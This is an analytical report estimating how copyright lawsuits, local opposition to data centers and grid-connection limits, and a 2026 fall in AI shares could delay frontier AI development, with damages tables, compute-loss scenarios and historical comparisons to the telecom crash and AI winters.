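If blocking removed a quarter of developers' text, less than four months of growth would make up for it, because training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year. A 10 percent loss would take about six weeks to make up. The true setback could be larger because the blocked sites are better than average, or smaller because companies keep the pages they collected before the blocking began.

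Even without copyright limits, developers had reason to look for substitutes for human writing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they would use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032.

### What a defeat could cost

The publishers want damages for each article, so the table applies several rates to 10.8 million articles and compares the totals with OpenAI's spending of about $19 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

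| Award per article | Total | OpenAI's spending over |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the legal minimum | $2.2 billion | 10 days |
| $750, the usual minimum | $8.1 billion | 39 days |
| $3,000, about Anthropic's rate | $32.4 billion | 5 months |
| $150,000, the maximum | $1.6 trillion | 21 years |

The damages in the last row would bankrupt OpenAI, and a judge would almost certainly reduce them. The court could also count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work, which would reduce the damages in every row. If OpenAI paid $8.1 billion over a year entirely out of its research compute budget, its research would run about 5 percent slower under the square-root rule, losing roughly three weeks of progress. If it paid $32.4 billion over two years, it would lose nearly three months. Both estimates apply to OpenAI alone, and investors might cover much of the bill.

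Large AI companies could afford to license books. In a 2024 deal, HarperCollins reportedly licensed titles for AI training at $5,000 each for three years. Judge Alsup found that a model trained mostly on other text would still need hundreds of thousands of books. Licensing half a million books at that price would cost about $830 million a year, around 1 percent of OpenAI's spending.

The rest of the web is much harder to license, because millions of people own it and most are difficult to find. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports OpenAI's side, Sag (2026) calls licensing at that scale impossible. Congress could set a standard fee, as it does for songs on internet radio. Without one, companies would be limited to large archives whose owners they could pay, and would lose much of the web.

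Destroying files, as Anthropic must, changes little if the company can lawfully buy the same books, but destroying a model would matter more. American judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times asked in its complaint for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles.

An order limited to GPT-4 would hardly matter because the model is more than three years old. An order covering every model trained on the articles would make OpenAI clean its data, repeat pretraining and redo every later step. If that took six months, OpenAI would fall almost as far behind as the best Chinese models are now. Judges have to consider the public interest before issuing such an order, and they often suspend one during an appeal. The government is also backing OpenAI, so the chance that a broad order takes effect before the end of 2027 seems to be a few percent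 at most.

### Which of these could delay the frontier

To slow frontier AI development, a ruling would have to stop all the leading companies from training on unlicensed text at about the same time. A Supreme Court decision against fair use could do that, though companies would still have several ways to carry on. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warns that a victory for the Times could severely disrupt the industry's business models.

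AI companies could train on other data. Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books by spending more on writers, engineers and computing. In 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI trained two small models only on openly licensed and public-domain text. These performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models trained with similar compute. The dataset was several times smaller than Llama 3's, so the result doesn't show that the approach works for frontier models. However, much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on text such as newspaper articles. Companies can also generate training text with existing models, although a judge might restrict the use of text from an unlawfully trained model too.

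AI companies could also train their models abroad. Japan and Singapore allow copying for machine analysis even when the purpose is commercial. But a company might not be able to sell the resulting model at home, because importing it could be illegal if it contains copies of its training data. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about whether models contain such copies. Chinese developers would be largely beyond an American court's reach, so a strict American ruling could narrow the American lead.

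The courts are also slow. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and won its appeal in 2026, more than five years after Ross had closed, blaming the cost of the suit. A lawsuit can therefore close a startup long before any judgment, but OpenAI and Google can afford to wait. The Times case is almost three years old and has no ruling on fair use, and appeals would probably last into 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, no final judgment will arrive in time to delay it. If that milestone comes in the 2030s instead, a Supreme Court defeat could delay the whole industry by several months while companies rebuilt their training data, or by less if they had already replaced some of it during the appeals.

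## Opposition to data centers and the politics of electricity

A town can ban data centers in a single vote. These buildings hold the chips that train and run AI, so if enough towns refuse them, AI companies will end up with less compute than they planned. On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 measures, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

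### What people voted for

Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned them entirely, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A megawatt supplies roughly 800 American homes, and the largest AI sites will need more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Some of the seven Illinois measures were only advisory. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

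Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land use. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also found anger over pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years. Supporters pointed to jobs and property tax revenue, without much success. Several of the Ohio bans won more than 70 percent of the vote.

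Nobody seems to have added up the planned capacity that the votes affect, but two of the projects total up to 2.2 gigawatts. Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, where residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project, according to *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem is only getting bigger* (Herrera, 2026). Janesville, Wisconsin, must now ask its voters before approving any project above $450 million on a former car factory site, where a developer has proposed an 800-megawatt campus (Ballotpedia, 2026). Many of the other towns had no project to stop and were acting in advance. The recall in Piqua may matter more than the bans, because local officials elsewhere will have noticed it.

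### Polls and the midterm results

In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) reports that a 2026 Gallup poll found 70 percent opposed to one. The polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much opinion changed. In Ohio, 71 percent said in October that they favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

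Americans are also wary of AI itself. In a 2025 Pew survey, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. How long the opposition lasts depends partly on its source. Companies can calm people who are worried about their bills by paying more of the costs, but they can do little to satisfy people who don't want AI built at all.

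The elections gave opponents of data centers several powerful allies. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for a pause in data center construction. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's largest electric utility, for the first time since 1996. A network of political groups funded partly by AI investors spent millions of dollars on the elections and achieved little. Ruddock adds that few statewide races are decided by a single issue, and that voters were also angry about grocery prices and corruption.

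Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. But Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, describes President Trump as perhaps the industry's biggest booster. He can veto any federal limit on data center construction, though states can act without him.

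### Moratoria

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul halted those that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Maine's legislature had already passed a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, part of the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, DCD reported. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban in June.

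Texas matters most because so much construction happens there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to audit the data centers waiting for a connection before approving any more. ERCOT had already planned to check many of them, but the order made those checks happen sooner and added requirements. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects that would use about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the grid's record peak demand (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

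Abbott's order exempted sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power, and sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid (KWBU, 2026). ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December, and state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). As of August, the order had not changed the April 9, 2027 deadline for the study that decides who can connect (The Texas Lawbook, 2026). If that date holds, the pause will have delayed projects waiting to connect very little. Abbott still lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on a moratorium that would last until lawmakers pass new protections.

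### How much the opposition has stopped

Three groups count the data center projects that local opposition has stopped. Heatmap, an energy news site, counts cancellations that follow sustained opposition. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a stricter tally by Relae, a climate company. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, also counts delayed projects.

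| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |
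| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion |

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) says its total for cancellations is probably too low, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. It also found that roughly $1 trillion of investment faces opposition, and that about half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026 were eventually canceled.

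None of these totals is in gigawatts, which would be a better measure of compute. *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (Gizmodo, 2026) reports that Heatmap's survey for 2025 found 25 canceled projects that would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. By September, the projects canceled in 2026 were already worth more than twice as much in dollars, which comes to at least 9 gigawatts at the same ratio of power to money. The Janesville campus would cost $10 billion per gigawatt, and at that price $260 billion would have bought 26 gigawatts. The 26-gigawatt estimate is probably too high, because some companies include chips in their totals, and chips cost far more than the building.

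By comparison, US data centers will draw 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026, about 18 gigawatts more than in 2025, according to S&P Global. The cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 therefore equal six to seventeen months of growth at that rate. Leodex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that the 6.5 gigawatts under construction in Texas are a fifth of the national total, which implies about 32 gigawatts nationwide.

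But developers also propose far more than they will build. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts of data center capacity planned worldwide for 2026, although data centers take 12 to 18 months to build. Shortages of power and grid equipment were partly responsible. Some of the projects that neighbors defeated would have failed anyway.

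### How a site gets power

Winning over the neighbors is only one step. To run on grid electricity, a developer also has to go through the following process.

1. The developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power by a certain date. In Texas this took little more than filling in a form, so speculators joined the line with no financing, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.
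2. Engineers simulate the grid on its worst days, such as a heat wave during which a major line fails, and work out which lines and substations the new site would overload.
3. The request waits in a queue, because each approval changes the results for everyone behind it. ERCOT had been studying requests one at a time until more than 1,800 projects piled up. It now studies them in groups, starting with projects that have land and money.
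4. The utility makes an offer, which may be partial. A developer that wants 500 megawatts by 2028 might get 100 now and the rest when the utility has upgraded its lines, in an example from Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid*.
5. The utility builds a substation and any new lines. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, and a long transmission line can take a decade, because it crosses the land of many owners and several governments have to approve it.

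Waiting times for power vary widely. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, told developers that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years. Projects in the first Texas group will learn in April 2027 how much power they can have, and some will then have to wait for new power lines.

Speculative requests lengthen the lines for grid connections. Texas has requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90 percent of that is for data centers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. In Ohio, regulators approved a rule in 2025 that makes new data centers above 25 megawatts pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. A state that discourages speculative requests may therefore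 seem to be losing a lot of investment while serious developers get their power sooner.

### Who pays

A data center developer usually pays for the line to its own site, but all electricity customers often share the cost of strengthening the wider grid and keeping enough power plants running. In the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, the price paid to power plants for being available when needed rose about ninefold in a single auction for 2025. PJM's independent monitor blamed data centers for much of the increase. Fortune (2026) reports a projection that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent.

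State lawmakers have begun to shift costs onto data centers. A 2025 Texas law requires electricity users that draw 75 megawatts or more to disclose information about their plans and cut their consumption in grid emergencies, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). New York's state government wants large developers to contribute to grid upgrades. At least 25 states considered bills in 2026 to reduce tax breaks for data centers, and eight passed them, according to CBPP (2026), a policy research group in Washington.

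The federal government has mostly tried to speed up connections. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national rules for electricity users that draw more than 20 megawatts. Under his proposal, these users would pay for all the grid upgrades they make necessary, and those willing to cut their use at busy times would have their connection requests studied faster. Two months later the commission ordered PJM to write rules for data centers located beside a power plant.

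The extra charges are small for an AI company. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at $50 billion or more, mostly for chips and other equipment. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion a year. A gigawatt running constantly uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so paying an extra $40 for each would add about $350 million, or 3.5 percent, to that yearly cost. Leaving the site idle for one month with its chips already installed would waste more than $800 million.

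### Ways around the queue

Those sums explain why companies pay for their own power plants. In 2024, xAI got its first Memphis data center running in 122 days by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025, environmental lawyers had counted 35 turbines at the site. Companies that generate their own power can skip the grid study, and in Texas they were also exempt from Abbott's pause.

Companies can't do this everywhere, though. GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, said in late 2025 that it had almost nothing left to sell before 2029. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but burn more fuel for the same electricity. They also produce fumes and noise, which neighbors object to, and need air pollution permits that opponents can challenge.

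Another way is to use the grid only when it has power to spare. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing US grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up about 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year. That equals about 22 hours at full power, but most cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. A company could run on batteries during those hours or slow down a training run. The 76 gigawatts would cover more than four years of growth at the 2026 rate without new power plants, although some local lines would still need upgrading.

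### Whether projects can move

A company that loses one site can look for another, and a large company usually has others in progress. The data centers that train AI don't need to be near users, so companies can build them in almost any county with enough power. Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, told investors in September that it has backup options and doesn't assume every site will open on time. Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, expects companies to shift projects and bear more of the costs while construction continues.

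A local vote doesn't always stop a project. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). The developer had sued, and the township settled.

A developer that moves a project to a new site needs new land, new permits and a new place in the queue for a grid connection, followed by 12 to 18 months of construction. The project may also meet the same opposition there, since groups are now fighting data centers in 49 states (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). Some governments have begun to pass restrictions before any developer arrives, so a developer turned away from one county may find restrictions already in place in the next (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

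Moving data centers abroad is harder. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is a partner and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. No local vote is likely to stop it, but its chips need American export licenses. Iranian drone strikes also damaged Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Even the finished campus would replace less than four months of growth in American data center capacity.

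China can build power plants much faster than the United States. It added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 49 in the United States. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants, but the difference is still enormous. For now, chips limit China more than electricity does, since Huawei's output is only a few percent of Nvidia's. If Chinese factories solve that problem in the 2030s and American towns are still refusing data centers, the United States could lose part of its lead because it lacks sites and power.

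### A limit on compute or a higher price

Opposition has grown fast enough that some people think it is becoming a real limit. Canceled projects rose from 6 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and Heatmap's dollar total for 2026 is already more than double its 2025 total. Others think opposition only moves projects and makes them more expensive, and they can point to the companies' spending, which Heatmap expects to exceed $800 billion in 2026.

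Most U.S. data centers due to open in 2027 are already progressing, while those planned for 2028 or later face more regulatory risk, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). New limits on grid connections or permits generally exempt sites that already have approval, so even a strict state moratorium passed in early 2027 would hardly reduce compute before 2028.

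For a rough estimate of what could happen after that, suppose compute would otherwise double every six months, as in Gan's model. From January 2028, companies lose a fixed share of the new compute they would have installed each year, and can't replace it elsewhere. The delay estimates assume that progress is proportional to growth in compute.

| Share of new compute lost | Compute after one year, compared with no loss | Delay to a milestone otherwise due in January 2030 |
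|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% lower | 6 weeks |
| 25% | 19% lower | 4 months |
| 50% | 38% lower | 12 months |

The actual delays would probably be shorter. AI that helps with research makes progress less dependent on compute, and each generation of chips does more work per watt, so companies can add compute at sites they already have. Companies short of power could also serve fewer customers to keep power for their research.

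A loss of about 10 percent seems the most realistic of the three. Developers have many more proposals than they need, companies can afford to pay far more for power, and the broadest pause so far exempted most of the sites that were about to open. A 25 percent loss would probably require moratoria of a year or more in Texas and several other large states at once. That is possible now that the next governors of Texas and Georgia both support a pause, but landowners, builders and towns that want the tax revenue will press them not to impose one. A loss of half would require something like a national ban, which Trump would almost certainly veto if Congress passed it before his term ends in January 2029.

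## The 2026 fall in AI shares and the effect of an investment bust

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, two days after voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot. It was the index's largest one-day drop since April 2025 and left it almost 12 percent below its October 6 record. Nvidia lost 9 percent and its rival AMD 17 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

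Chip shares did worst over the autumn as a whole. Their main index, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, fell 15 percent in October and 12 percent in November, losing a quarter of its value in two months. It had last fallen more than 10 percent in two consecutive months in 2008, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). But the index had more than doubled between January and its June record, so at the end of November it was still up 33 percent for the year. It fell another 6.4 percent on December 4.

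### Why investors sold

Investors gave several reasons for selling on November 5. US interest rates had risen since late summer, which made it harder for smaller companies to borrow for data centers. The Democrats' victory also raised the prospect of construction pauses, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated could put at risk about 30 percent of the data center capacity expected in 2028. Both concerns added to an older doubt about whether AI would ever earn back what companies were spending on it.

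The previous week's earnings reports had added to that doubt. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13 percent in a day, their worst ever one-day drop, after growth in search advertising slowed. Amazon reported a sharp fall in free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying its bills and capital expenditure (Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*).

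Some of the fall had little to do with AI funding. Intel's shares dropped 29 percent on October 30 after it forecast a long slump in sales of personal computers, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* attributes that day's losses across the chip industry to Intel. In late November chip shares soared because a chief executive was reinstated, then lost most of the gain in a new selloff the next day, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (2026). The chip index is therefore a poor measure of how willing investors are to pay for AI.

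The December 4 fall was more directly connected to news about AI companies. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target. Nvidia had also said it would file its quarterly report late (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

### What has changed since

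Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, two weeks after the worst day of the fall. It sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). On December 4 the shares were trading about 45 percent above the sale price.

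OpenAI, by contrast, is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, although it has already lowered both its target valuation and the amount it wants to raise (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). It still plans to list its shares in 2027.

The clearest sign of trouble is in the debt market. CoreWeave is the best known of the "neoclouds", companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. On November 5 the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record 12.7 percent per year of the amount insured. If lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default, as traders usually assume, that price implies a roughly one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

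Spending plans are harder to judge because most of the biggest chip buyers last described theirs in late October, before the worst falls. None of these buyers appears to have announced a cut. Their next earnings reports, due in late January and February, will be the first good evidence of whether their plans have changed. Microsoft has begun to watch some neocloud projects more closely.

### How a fall in share prices reaches a training run

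A fall in share prices makes it harder for companies to raise money, though it does not take away the chips they already have. How much this matters depends on where each company gets its money.

| Who pays for compute | Main source of money | Effect of a lasting fall in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Profits from other businesses, with some borrowing | Shareholders press them to spend less |
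| Anthropic | Sales of shares, and increasingly revenue | New shares bring in less, but it has plenty of cash |
| OpenAI | Private investors and revenue | The next funding round is smaller or fails |
| CoreWeave, Nebius and other neoclouds | Loans | Loans become too expensive to renew |

The neoclouds would fail first. They have to keep refinancing their loans, and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their value in the month before November 5. If a neocloud failed, construction of its unfinished data centers would stop. Its finished ones would probably keep running under new owners, because lenders recover more from a working data center than from an idle one.

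The two leading AI companies could last longer without new investment. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing and should now have about $200 billion. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a person who spoke to Forlini. If most of that is cash, OpenAI could continue at this rate for almost three years.

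Anthropic's operations paid for little of its growth in 2026. They brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The company raised $65 billion from investors in May and another $81 billion in November. The debt behind its growth is less visible because other companies do the borrowing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a company that borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

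### How firm the orders are

Anthropic has signed contracts for compute worth $630 billion, by Tully's count, and can't cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the total as high as $750 billion. In June, Anthropic's contracts with customers guaranteed it only $10.8 billion of future revenue, about a fortieth of the $441 billion.

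This mismatch protects research at first, because a company that must pay for chips anyway will use them. Contracts like these would keep compute arriving through a short bust. But if customers left and Anthropic ran short of cash, it would have to cut spending. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, four times what it spent serving customers. Cutting service would also cut revenue, so most of the savings would have to come from research, and training runs would be among the first things cut.

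Some contracts also commit buyers to much less than their headline value. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, about $45 billion in total. But either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

### Funding in steps

Epoch AI argues that investors will fund perhaps a tenfold increase in compute at a time, rather than a thousandfold increase all at once, because nobody knows what the larger increase would earn and a mistake would be ruinous. After each increase, they wait for companies to sell the resulting models, then decide whether to fund the next one or stop.

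Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model, because companies go from renting chips to building data centers and then to paying for new chip factories. It calculated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute, then worth more than $15 billion, would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year. Allowing for the longer waits moved that date to about 2035, even without an investment bust.

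Amazon's latest investment in Anthropic follows this pattern. Amazon paid $5 billion upfront and will pay up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. OpenAI is an example of a disappointing step. Customers disliked its latest model, revenue stopped growing, and investors hesitated to fund the next round.

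Under this argument, a bust means that companies don't fund the next step, which affects compute only once the projects from the last step are finished. Data centers typically take one to two years to build, so a decision in early 2027 not to invest would mostly reduce the compute available from 2028 onward. Companies could delay the effect on training for a while by using a larger share of their chips for it. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, but companies have probably used up some of that slack since.

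### The telecom crash

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Many believed a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products. The Nasdaq fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on its network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was the largest in American history at the time.

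After the telecom crash, the fiber stayed in the ground, most of it unused, and the price of long-distance capacity collapsed. An investor from Singapore bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million. Online video and cloud computing later grew on networks whose first owners had lost nearly everything. Telecom investment roughly halved, but the boom and crash together probably made internet services arrive sooner than they otherwise would have.

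Like those telecom companies, the neoclouds have borrowed heavily on forecasts of demand, and some suppliers are again helping customers pay. Anthropic says that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, which make the memory that AI chips need, joined a 2026 funding round for the company. Broadcom's guarantee has a similar effect. If Broadcom had to honor it, trouble at one AI company would spread to a supplier of several others.

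The AI buildout differs from the 1990s fiber buildout in two important ways. Most of that fiber had not been switched on when the crash came, whereas OpenAI had so little compute to spare in September that it turned away subscribers. Fiber also works for decades, and engineers kept increasing how much data each strand could carry by replacing the equipment at its ends, while an AI chip is outdated within a few years. Anyone who bought a bankrupt neocloud would get cheap compute for only a short time, though the building and its grid connection would keep their value.

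### The AI winters

The funding cuts known as AI winters are less encouraging. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the government withdrew support from most of the universities doing AI research. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, moved its money toward projects with a clear military use.

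The second AI winter began with a commercial failure. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and often ran them on computers built for AI. Cheaper general-purpose machines destroyed the market for those computers in 1987. The programs were expensive to maintain, and DARPA cut its AI spending again.

Research slowed but did not stop. Backpropagation, a method companies still use to train neural networks, became widely known in 1986, and a few groups kept working on it through the second winter. It is hard to say how many years the cuts delayed progress, because neural networks needed far more computing power than anyone had at the time. That power became available anyway, because people bought faster computers for other reasons.

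As before the earlier AI winters, frontier research in 2026 depends on a fairly small group of funders who share a belief about what it will lead to. If they lost that belief, they could stop funding research even while existing products sold well. Unlike the earlier winters, a new one could also slow the development of better chips, because AI companies are now among Nvidia's main customers.

But AI had few paying customers in those decades and now has millions. A bust in the next few years would therefore probably look more like the telecom crash, with heavy losses for lenders and shareholders while most of the equipment keeps running.

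### Two years of flat spending

If capital expenditure stopped growing in 2027 and 2028, companies would still get more compute each year, because the same money would buy better chips. The assumptions behind this calculation are that spending doubled every year up to 2026, a dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year, and companies retire chips after five years.

This estimate counts the compute bought in 2026 as one unit. Companies spent half as much in 2025, and each dollar bought 1/1.4 as much compute, so that year's purchases added 1 ÷ (2 × 1.4), or 0.36 units. Purchases in 2024, 2023 and 2022 added 0.13, 0.05 and 0.02, for a total of about 1.55 units at the end of 2026. If spending stays flat after 2026, companies add 1.4 units in 2027 and 1.96 in 2028.

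In the comparison case, spending instead grows 50 percent a year, from the $800 billion that Heatmap expects for 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2028. Doubling twice more from the 2026 level would take it to $3.2 trillion, about a tenth of the American economy, so growth seems likely to slow even without a bust. In the flat case, spending resumes growing at 50 percent a year in 2029.

| End of | Compute if spending grows 50% a year (2026 = 1) | Compute if spending is flat for two years | Shortfall | Time behind |
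|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 19% | 3 months |
| 2028 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 39% | 8 months |
| 2029 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 48% | 10 months |

Compute triples during the two years of flat spending. The gap keeps widening after spending recovers, because companies restart from a much lower level of purchases than if spending had kept growing, and the setback eventually reaches 13 months. If spending stayed flat for good, growth in compute would fall toward 40 percent a year, all of it from better chips.

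Chip aging would have little effect at first. Companies bought 88 percent of the compute in place at the end of 2026 within the previous two years, so they have few old chips to retire. Even if chips lasted only three years, compute in the flat case would still grow 2.9-fold by the end of 2028. Aging would matter much more in a longer bust, when the many chips bought in 2025 and 2026 wore out and companies had to spend much of their money replacing them.

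A bust might also make chips cheaper. If Nvidia cut its prices by a quarter to keep its customers, the same money would buy a third more compute, and the shortfall at the end of 2028 would shrink from 39 to 25 percent. But spending could fall instead of staying flat. If it halved, as telecom investment roughly did, compute would still double by the end of 2028 but would be 14 months behind.

If time horizons keep pace with compute, flat spending would delay a milestone otherwise due at the end of 2028 by about eight months, and one due at the end of 2027 by three. AI that helps with research should shorten both delays. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, before flat spending would make any noticeable difference.

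### Whether revenue now pays for the spending

The strongest reason to doubt that a bust is coming is that AI companies' sales have grown rapidly. In December 2025 Cahn (2025), an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, pointed out in *AI in 2026* that AI was earning only tens of billions of dollars a year while companies planned to invest trillions over the next five years. Since then Anthropic's revenue has risen from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. The third-quarter rate is about $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total for the two companies to $118 billion.

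Anthropic's business is also in better shape than its reported net loss of $104 billion in nine months suggests. In the first half of the year, most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Excluding the increase and some other items, including pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in those six months. In the second quarter it earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, up from 67 cents at the end of 2025.

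The industry as a whole is further from recovering its investment. Recovering the $800 billion of 2026 spending alone over a chip's five-year life takes $160 billion a year, before electricity, staff costs or profit. Anthropic and OpenAI together don't earn that much. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also make money from AI in their own products, but they don't report it in a way that lets outsiders add it up.

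Revenue can therefore support the spending only if it keeps growing quickly. Another year like 2026 would close much of the gap. But OpenAI's revenue has been flat for two months, after growing 50 percent between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth to slow.

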